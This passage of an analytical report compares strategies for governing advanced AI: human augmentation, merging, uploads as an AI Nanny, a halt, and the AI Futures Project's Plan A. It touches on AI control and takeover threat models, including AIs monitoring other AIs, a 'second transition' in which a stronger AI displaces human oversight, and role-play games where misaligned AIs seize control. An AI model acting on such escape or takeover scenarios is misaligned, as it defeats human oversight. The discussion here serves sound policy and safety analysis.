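Those models are now badly out of date, and METR later studied Anthropic and attributed most of a doubling in the company's pace to AI. But that speedup doesn't show how much the people still contribute. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Ethan Goh and colleagues saw the same pattern that year in a trial with 50 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnosing difficult cases, those without it scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored about 92.

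Using a tool can also leave people less able to work without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems, but scored 17 per cent lower than other students when they took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers more than doubled the number of practice problems solved and largely avoided this harm, but didn't raise exam scores.

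## Whether augmentation could keep humans in control

People who propose augmentation as a defence against dangerous AI have four aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have suggested that people merge with AI to keep up with it. Others want the first very powerful mind to be developed from a human one, for instance an upload that stops anyone from building dangerous AI. The fourth and least exotic aim is to keep people as working parts of organisations that become superintelligent as a whole.

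### Smarter people to solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who were sure they could make gold, in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on their book's website. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments expose them, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody to run a second experiment. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and people one or two steps beyond him might learn to notice their own biases and know when an idea would fail. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that ordinary researchers given a hundred years would still pick a plausible solution that doesn't work and kill everyone.

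The plan also relies on people being "pre-aligned". A modestly smarter person would have the same kind of brain and basic emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares would raise intelligence slowly, start with visibly altruistic people and put them in a well-designed institution. They accept that such a group might try to seize power, but consider this easier to prevent than a takeover by an AI that nobody understands. Another page on the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that smarter people might negotiate better treaties and might speed up medicine and science enough to weaken the case for building AGI.

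*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay by someone who works on human intelligence amplification, makes a shorter argument called the reversal test. It argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it probably reduces the risk. The first premise is doubtful, because a population that wasn't clever enough to build AGI would be in no danger from it. The risk may therefore rise with intelligence before it falls.

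The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, explains why it might still be rising. Theoretical AI research needs hard ideas and few computers, so extra geniuses would speed it up a lot. Regulation depends more on legwork, negotiation and the time people take to absorb a new danger, so it would speed up less and might fall behind. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects enhanced people to improve both alignment and capability research, which would leave the world in a similar position.

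This objection is a particular problem for a plan that depends on a halt, because compute limits become weaker as algorithms improve, and an enhanced generation would include people able to improve algorithms on a few chips. The first essay replies that smarter researchers would see the danger and refuse to build AGI, and that others would find it harder to dismiss their warnings. Some would refuse, but understanding the danger hasn't stopped today's developers. Altman still runs OpenAI, although he has described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us" (quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*).

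### How long a child takes to grow up

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. METR's measure of AI task length stood at about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 4.3 months. A forty-year career is about 80,000 working hours, or 16.3 doublings from one hour. For a child conceived now and born in September 2027, the race looks like this:

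| Time for AI task length to double | Year it reaches a forty-year career | Child's age |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 2031 | 3 |
| 7 months | 2034 | 7 |
| 12 months | 2041 | 13 |
| 18 months | 2049 | 21 |
| 24 months | 2057 | 30 |

AI progress would have to slow by a factor of about four for the child to finish a degree first. The trend may not last that long, and it mainly covers tasks that a program can grade. But even if the tasks AI could handle in real work were only a fortieth as long, the same growth would close that gap in about two years.

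According to an author's reply in the comments on part 2 of *HIA and X-risk*, AGI may well take long enough for genetic methods to matter, and brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory work much faster. But no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on either possibility. They write that their plan can't run alongside AI development, and that enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment after AI companies stop.

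A halt would then have to last about 25 years for the first children to grow up, and perhaps 40 for them to finish their work. If the halt had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 25 years and a 45 per cent chance of lasting 40. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of collapse, those figures fall to 28 and 13 per cent.

### Merging with AI

Merging is meant to avoid this wait by improving adults. Altman argued for it in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. The Nation (2026) quotes him as writing that humanity could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could "figure out what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) According to The Debrief, he expected two intelligent species to come into conflict and considered a merge "probably our best-case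 scenario".

Altman's idea of a merge ranged from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports. OpenAI has since invested in his brain-interface company, Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* predicts that such interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI".

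Turchin and colleagues argue that if an AI grew around a human core, there would be no separate agent to align. They add that the alignment problem would return if the core's ethics differed from the rest of humanity's.

Speed is the other difficulty. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) notes that human thinking would limit how fast a human-AI system could work, so a separate AGI would surely be faster. People seem to think at about 10 bits a second, however quickly a device sends them data. A person merged with an AI might be much better informed and still need a minute to make a decision that a separate AI makes in a millisecond. Friendship with a chatbot wouldn't solve this, and might weaken human control if the person came to rely on the chatbot's judgement.

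The newsletter Hyperdimensional defends merging partly because the alternative, strict limits on AI, would require unprecedented government surveillance. Truthdig objects that Altman's good outcome would itself end the human species. That is fair if machines replace most of the brain, but not if people have implants. Neither kind of merge would stop someone else from running an AI with no human in it.

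### People inside organisations, and the second transition

Keeping people inside organisations requires no surgery or new biology, and the self-improving organisations that Turchin and colleagues favour are one way to do it. They also suggest that if takeoff lasted years, countries could evolve into "AI-states" that kept most of their laws, people and territory. Familiar institutions would then remain to hold the AI's users to account.

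Competition makes this arrangement unstable. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of AI work and 10 hours of human review. Review is 9 per cent of the total, and few managers would risk removing it. If the AI becomes a hundred times as fast, its work takes one hour and review takes 91 per cent of the time. A rival that skipped the review would finish eleven times as fast.

People may also stop adding anything to what machines can do alone. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner can add little.

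Bostrom has described what happens next as a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI that no longer needs humans appears within a system that includes them. Turchin and colleagues conclude that any such system would need an AI police force to prevent this. The other three aims would need one too. While enhanced researchers worked, someone would need to stop careless developers. Merged people and uploads would need protection from AIs without human limits. An organisation could keep its human reviewers and stay competitive only if its competitors had to keep theirs.

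### An upload as governor

Turchin and colleagues mention a proposal for a single upload to serve as an AI Nanny and prevent the creation of any other superintelligence. Eth gives several reasons to trust uploads more than AGI built from scratch. Uploads would inherit human compassion, psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in human minds, and brains tolerate small errors. An upload of ordinary intelligence would also be unlikely to take over the world immediately, since billions of people with the same intelligence have not done so.

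Bostrom was less convinced. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a section of his book, he noted that a copy of a person good enough to do useful work might not be accurate enough to preserve that person's values, and that human nature isn't obviously a good model. His main concern was that more powerful AI would probably follow uploads, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

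Eth replies that uploads could make the later transition to AGI safer because they would think faster and could include unusually intelligent and ethical people. Whether this justifies creating them depends on how much risk they add and how much they remove. Suppose going straight to AGI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If creating uploads carried a 5 per cent risk, they would reduce the overall risk only if they cut the later risk below about 26 per cent. If creating them carried a 20 per cent risk, the later risk would have to fall below 12.5 per cent.

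The upload would probably come too late, because AGI is likely to arrive first, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay whose author used an AI model for many of the rough calculations. The essay estimates that even with AGI's help, the first upload would take at least another six months, and probably over a year. One upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, mostly for memory, and would cost about $40,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times human speed, far below the thousandfold speed-up that Eth cites from the economist Robin Hanson. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

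A governor that slow could not watch the world's computers by itself. It would need ordinary AIs for surveillance and enforcement, and aligning those AIs is the problem the upload was meant to get around. Power could also corrupt a human mind, a danger Goertzel thought an AI Nanny would avoid.

The essay argues that uploads would be useful only during a worldwide halt, and that spending on them now probably wouldn't help much. If a halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and an upload takes T months to build, finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of finishing before the halt collapses by about Δ × h × e^(−hT), which is at most Δ/(eT). The essay estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would shorten a 12-month build by about 0.3 months, which raises the chance by less than 1 percentage point.

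*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would learn to copy useful parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole person, and that AI companies could use those parts. Solving between 5 and 95 per cent of whole brain emulation would therefore make the world more dangerous. If researchers filled the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, the resulting system might be capable but not very human. One commenter would make an exception for mapping the brain areas behind innate drives such as compassion, because this could help alignment without making AI much more powerful.

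The 2026 essay estimates that $100 million of research on uploads would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The two essays are compatible if today's small programmes are nearly harmless, because a programme large enough to produce an upload would have to reveal much more about how the brain works.

### Whether a changed mind keeps its values

Small chemical changes alter how people think and feel. Antidepressants change emotional processing, and lack of sleep badly impairs memory. If the rules for changing an upload's connections were slightly wrong, the upload might seem normal for minutes and then drift, like a person on a long course of the wrong drug. The essay on the AI transition warns that such an upload could be "effectively drunk or insane".

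Making an upload much more intelligent would be a far larger change. Eth expects uploads to refuse modifications that would turn them into people they didn't want to become, but uploads might not be able to predict what a modification would do. Operators could keep an unmodified copy and ask it to judge the modified one. This would work for small steps, but after many of them the original might no longer understand its successor's reasoning. It would then be in the same position as people today would be if they had to supervise a superintelligence.

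Genetic enhancement should change values less, because the children would grow up among other people. But clinics can select only for traits they can measure, and wisdom and good judgement are harder to measure than IQ. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that humans have a chance of telling kind people from somewhat sociopathic ones. People have often misjudged this when choosing leaders, and a candidate for enhancement would have a strong incentive to appear kind.

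### Policing copies, speed and military use

An upload would be a file, so its owner could copy it or run it faster, and a thief could steal it. If each upload needed 10,000 or more chips, inspectors could limit copies and speed by controlling access to large clusters, which satellites can often find. That might stop working if engineers found a way to run the same mind on fewer chips. The essay on the AI transition cites an estimate by Joe Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations a second may be enough to match the brain's abilities, which is roughly what one H100 chip can do. Nobody could find every copy of an upload that fitted on one chip.

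Uploads would need a halt to AI development, but that halt might also forbid them. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which would include an upload. It defines training as any process that improves an AI by "search/learning methods". If a simulated brain's learning counts as training, an upload would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations after 12 to 39 days of ordinary thought. Its makers would then need an exemption approved by two-thirds of the treaty's council.

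Enhanced people are harder to police than computers. A government could run a selection programme in ordinary fertility clinics, and other countries might not notice for twenty years. By then they could not reverse it, because the enhanced people would have rights. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that if one country kept enhancement to itself, its rivals might hurry to build AGI before the enhanced generation overtook them. Sharing enhancement would weaken that motive. The paper supports open access to enhancement for other reasons, including a moral duty to share it and the conflict that withholding it would justifiably cause.

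Armed forces are already interested in augmentation. In 2018 the American defence research agency DARPA began a programme to develop brain interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery, for tasks such as controlling drones. In 2020 France's defence ethics committee approved research on enhancing soldiers, but ruled out changes that would undermine their free will or their return to civilian life. No treaty deals specifically with either kind of work.

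The law is strictest on inherited genetic changes. Besides the national bans on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention prohibits any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants. About thirty countries have ratified it, though Britain and Germany have not. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison. These rules would block the genetic method with the largest possible gains, even for a government that wanted to use it for safety reasons.

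Selection among unedited embryos faces far fewer limits. US federal law doesn't restrict the traits that parents may choose, so a couple from a stricter country can travel there. No international body inspects fertility clinics, and doctors can also travel to avoid national rules. In 2016 a New York fertility specialist announced the birth of a baby with DNA from three people, after carrying out the embryo transfer in Mexico because American rules did not allow it.

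### Inequality, coercion and the welfare of uploads

Rich families would probably benefit first, since one round of IVF in the United States costs more than $10,000 before any genetic testing. Those children might use their advantages to buy enhancement for their own children. *HIA and X-risk part 1* acknowledges that a small group with sole access could escape society's control, but argues that wide access would help the majority restrain reckless people. Governments could pay for enhancement, as Israel already pays for IVF. But safety would then depend on how millions of enhanced people chose to use their abilities, because nobody could reserve enhancement for those who wanted to work on alignment.

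A programme that reserved augmentation for a selected group would raise the problem of coercion. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would guide the world through the arrival of superintelligence. A child can't agree to be born for that job, and might prefer to become a musician. Supporters can answer that parents already shape their children's lives, and that a free society would let these children refuse, though the programme would then have to produce many more of them than it needed. Adults would also face pressure from employers or commanding officers if colleagues with implants performed better.

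Yudkowsky and Soares's general reply to ethical objections is that the harms of enhancement have to be weighed against human extinction. They add that people who reject enhancement can still support a halt and argue about enhancement later.

The first ethical problem with uploads is that known scanning methods destroy the brain. A volunteer near death might accept this, but would be agreeing on behalf of every future copy. Commercial use would be worse. In Hanson's forecast, as Eth summarises it, market forces lead to many copies of the uploads that make the most profitable workers, and companies adjust their minds to increase that profit. Owners might also run an upload through years of experience to generate training data for cheaper versions of it.

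Any of this could hurt an upload only if the upload were conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living biological systems and not to computation, according to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude’s constitution*. If Seth is wrong, the first faulty uploads could suffer badly, and deleting a working one could amount to killing someone. If he is right, an upload would feel nothing, but it would probably still claim to have feelings, because it would behave like the person it was copied from. Its complaints would therefore be useless as evidence, and developers would have to decide how to treat it without knowing whether it was conscious.

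## How the strategies can be combined, and where they exclude one another

A ban only buys time, so something has to follow it. A defensive AGI needs time for testing, a network needs a way to keep rogue AIs small, and augmentation needs decades without AGI. Some strategies can supply what another lacks, but most pairs also conflict somewhere:

| Pair | How they help each other | Where they conflict |
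|---|---|---|
| Ban and defensive AGI | AI can help inspectors find violations, and a ban gives a joint project time | A national project would breach the ban |
| Ban and network | Chip controls keep rogue AIs small | A network needs many owners of advanced AI, and nobody can recall published weights |
| Ban and augmentation | A ban gives enhanced children time to grow up | Enhanced researchers might find algorithms that get around the ban |
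| Defensive AGI and network | AIs from several makers could check the defensive one | A system that can stop every rival ends the balance of power |
| Defensive AGI and augmentation | Smarter people might supervise it better | AGI may arrive long before those people do |
| Network and augmentation | Augmented people might keep more influence among AIs | Competition favours AIs that don't wait for people |

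Some of these conflicts disappear if countries adopt the strategies in the right order. They could halt their own projects first and later build one defensive system together, under an exemption from the ban that they had all approved. In the meantime, inspectors could use existing models to help search electricity records and review code, since this work doesn't require an AGI. But a ban that came after years of open-weight releases would leave capable models on private computers around the world.

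Some preparations are useful for several strategies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes better verification technology, more government insight into automated AI research, and stronger defences against AI-driven disruption. It also recommends extending the American lead over China. This would give the United States more time and bargaining power, but it could make China's leaders fear that the United States is seeking dominance.

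### Plan A: a slowdown with continued growth

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains the reasoning in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. (AI 2027 was the group's earlier scenario, which ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.) The deal develops in five stages:

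1. In 2029 the two governments pause AI development for about six months while they set up verification.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. The companies publish their research, including their training methods, but keep the model weights secret.
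4. In the mid-2030s development pauses again, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside secure data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them.
5. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. People continue to make policy, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

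Plan A therefore combines three of the four strategies. It prohibits rapid self-improvement and new advanced open-weight models, keeps a network of competing companies in many countries, and ends with something like an AI Nanny, which would refuse to take part in a coup or to launch missiles without good reason. Human augmentation has little part in the plan.

Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone else. The growth figures are among the least certain parts of the plan, but the safety measures don't depend on them.

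If the deal collapsed after several years of such growth, the parties would race again with far more chips than before. Kokotajlo suggests that a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A would therefore make new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side could also hold switches that disable the other's new chips.

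### The covert project

Neither government has to trust the other, because Plan A assumes that both may cheat. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author estimates that a competent covert Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. The scenario's example has about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric power station, when the world has about 200 million. These estimates are more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's, which left about 5 per cent of today's frontier chips untraced.

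A reply to a reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the hidden project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. Suppose the laboratories had been one year from superintelligence. The hidden project would need 30 years if research speed is proportional to compute, but about five and a half if speed rises only with the square root of compute. The AI Futures Project estimates somewhat more than a decade.

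Publishing research would help covert projects. The co-author estimates that about 38 per cent of lawful progress would leak to them in a usable form, compared with 7 per cent if governments isolated the auditors and tried to keep the algorithms secret. But with that secrecy, the public would learn almost nothing about whether the AIs were safe. Plan A includes open research despite these leaks because it lets rival companies and independent scientists spot dangerous work that a few inspectors might miss.

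### How likely Plan A is to work

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo expects roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous AI, and second most that the deal will break down. Another author estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown collapses or seriously degrades within ten years.

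*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent with ten well-run years of Plan A, 50 per cent with ten years of crude compute caps, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. The 95 per cent figure excludes deals that fail. If half of all such deals failed and then did no better than no slowdown, the overall chance under Plan A would be about 58 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, so they are weak evidence of what would happen.

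The group has also tested its ideas in about a hundred role-playing games. About ten began with the two countries already interested in a deal, and these went better on average. But in about two games, governments capped compute without being able to see how companies used it. Alignment research made little progress, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The games are useful for finding ways a plan can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it would, because a player decides whether the AIs are aligned.

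### Objections to Plan A

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed rules for destroying chips but none for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to learn on the job, which American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree to a ban. Few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two sides would settle such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that the group would accept a better procedure if someone designed it. That is an argument for the deal's value, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign it.

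The threat to destroy chips may also fail to deter cheating. In an objection discussed in the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Davidson points out that a country that punished a cheat would lose its own new data centres in return. If most of its economy ran on them, it might not act. Kokotajlo answers that the large loss is deliberate, because it keeps governments from destroying chips over a trade dispute. But a government could then get away with any violation that seemed probably safe. Nuclear deterrence has an advantage here because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous.

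Davidson would instead stop the growth in chips and let algorithms improve. A collapse would then be less sudden, because new data centres take time to build. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable variant, but would rather let the number of chips grow, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and safer designs may need more compute.

Other critics fear surveillance. Plan A would guarantee privacy for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of AI users' computing worldwide, a tiny share of the total. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that if most of the economy ran on AI, governments could read nearly everything. The author who replied said the plan would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on open weights. Lifting that ban would reduce surveillance but also give any covert project access to stronger models.

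The plan might also fail to delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader doubts that even the best monitoring would let people control for years millions of AIs as capable as top scientists. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects the US government to take over the AI companies, which would remove much of the competition that is supposed to spread power.

### Barnett and Scher's comparison

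In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four broad paths. They belong to the MIRI team that later drafted the treaty.

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI everywhere. They use it when they have the political will, possibly for decades.
- **US national project.** The US government races to superintelligence and uses it to shut down competing projects.
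- **Light touch.** Companies continue to develop AI with little regulation.
- **Threat of sabotage.** Rival countries slow one another down, as they would under MAIM.

Barnett and Scher rate each path on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that a harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
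| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project is the closest of these to a defensive AGI. It scores well on misuse because one government would keep the technology from terrorists, but it succeeds only if that government stays ahead, avoids war, solves alignment and restrains its own leaders. Light touch is the closest to a network of AGIs. Barnett and Scher expect light touch to end because governments will want control of AI that affects national security.

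One strategy can lead to another. A national project could conclude that its work is too dangerous and switch to a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends designing such a project to keep that option open and to continuously assess whether it is on course to solve alignment. However, stopping would be hard if a rival was close behind. Mutual sabotage could also develop into a halt, because countries may need to cooperate on monitoring to reliably interrupt each other's projects.

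Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgements, and the ratings favour a halt partly because the table describes a halt that lasts. The "low" rating for risk of war also depends on nobody having to enforce the halt against a nuclear power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the risk of collapse makes a full shutdown worse than a managed slowdown. If a halt had a constant 50 per cent chance of failing each decade, it would have an 18 per cent chance of lasting the 25 years that enhanced children need to grow up.

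Kokotajlo adds that a halt stops lawful projects while a hidden one catches up. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the pace of lawful research to stay ahead. Supporters of a halt can answer that staying ahead requires continued progress toward the systems people fear. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if it proved more feasible and more stable than Plan A.

A halt and Plan A need many of the same measures at the start, including chip registers, inspections and a way to stop training, but they diverge after that. The MIRI treaty bans some research and its publication and caps training at about the 2025 level, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish their research and keeps raising the cap. Governments could build Barnett and Scher's off switch before choosing between them.

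### The facts on which the choice turns

Much of the disagreement comes down to five uncertain facts:

| If it turns out that... | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment takes decades | Long ban, augmentation | Defensive AGI, Plan A's ten-year schedule |
| Alignment takes a few years | Defensive AGI, Plan A | Long ban, augmentation |
| Takeoff is fast | Early ban, the first defensive AGI | Network, augmentation |
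| Takeoff is slow | Network, gradual regulation | A race to build one dominant system |
| Inspectors can find hidden projects | Ban, Plan A | A national defensive AGI, which would be harder to justify |
| Hidden projects escape detection | Defensive AGI, better defences | Ban, Plan A |
| Defence can match attack | Network, open weights | Strict ban, single defensive AGI |
| Attack is much easier | Ban, defensive AGI | Network, open weights |
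| The great powers can agree | Ban, Plan A, joint defensive AGI | National defensive AGI |
| They cannot agree | National defensive AGI, network | Ban, Plan A, augmentation that depends on a ban |

Plan A works best if alignment is hard enough to justify the deal but solvable before the deal collapses. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade by themselves, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed might do so in a few years. If alignment is easy, misuse of power becomes the larger danger. A defensive AGI would then be technically safer, but a network would avoid giving one owner control over everyone.

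Takeoff speed and the risk from hidden projects are linked. Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months. Anyone who rejects a ban because a hidden cluster would soon defeat it should therefore be even more worried about an open race. This weakens the case for racing, though it doesn't make a ban easier to enforce. A slow takeoff that needs a lot of compute makes both problems easier, because inspectors have more time and more to look for.

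Whether defence works may depend on the technology. Kokotajlo expects well-funded defenders to handle most misuse by weak groups, with biological weapons as a possible exception. Barnett and Scher reject a strategy built on defence because of that exception. A network of AGIs might then be safe enough for most uses of AI if governments tightly restricted models that could help design a virus.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute, because the United States controls about 75 per cent of it and China about 15 per cent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The same paper urges smaller powers to build frontier models together, and such a project would have to join the agreement or become a target of it.

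China's willingness to sign a deal depends partly on who is ahead. The side that is behind has more reason to want a deal, so China might refuse if it expected to catch up, or if the deal made the American lead permanent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. That would show the American government was serious and would also slow Chinese developers, since much of their progress builds on American work.
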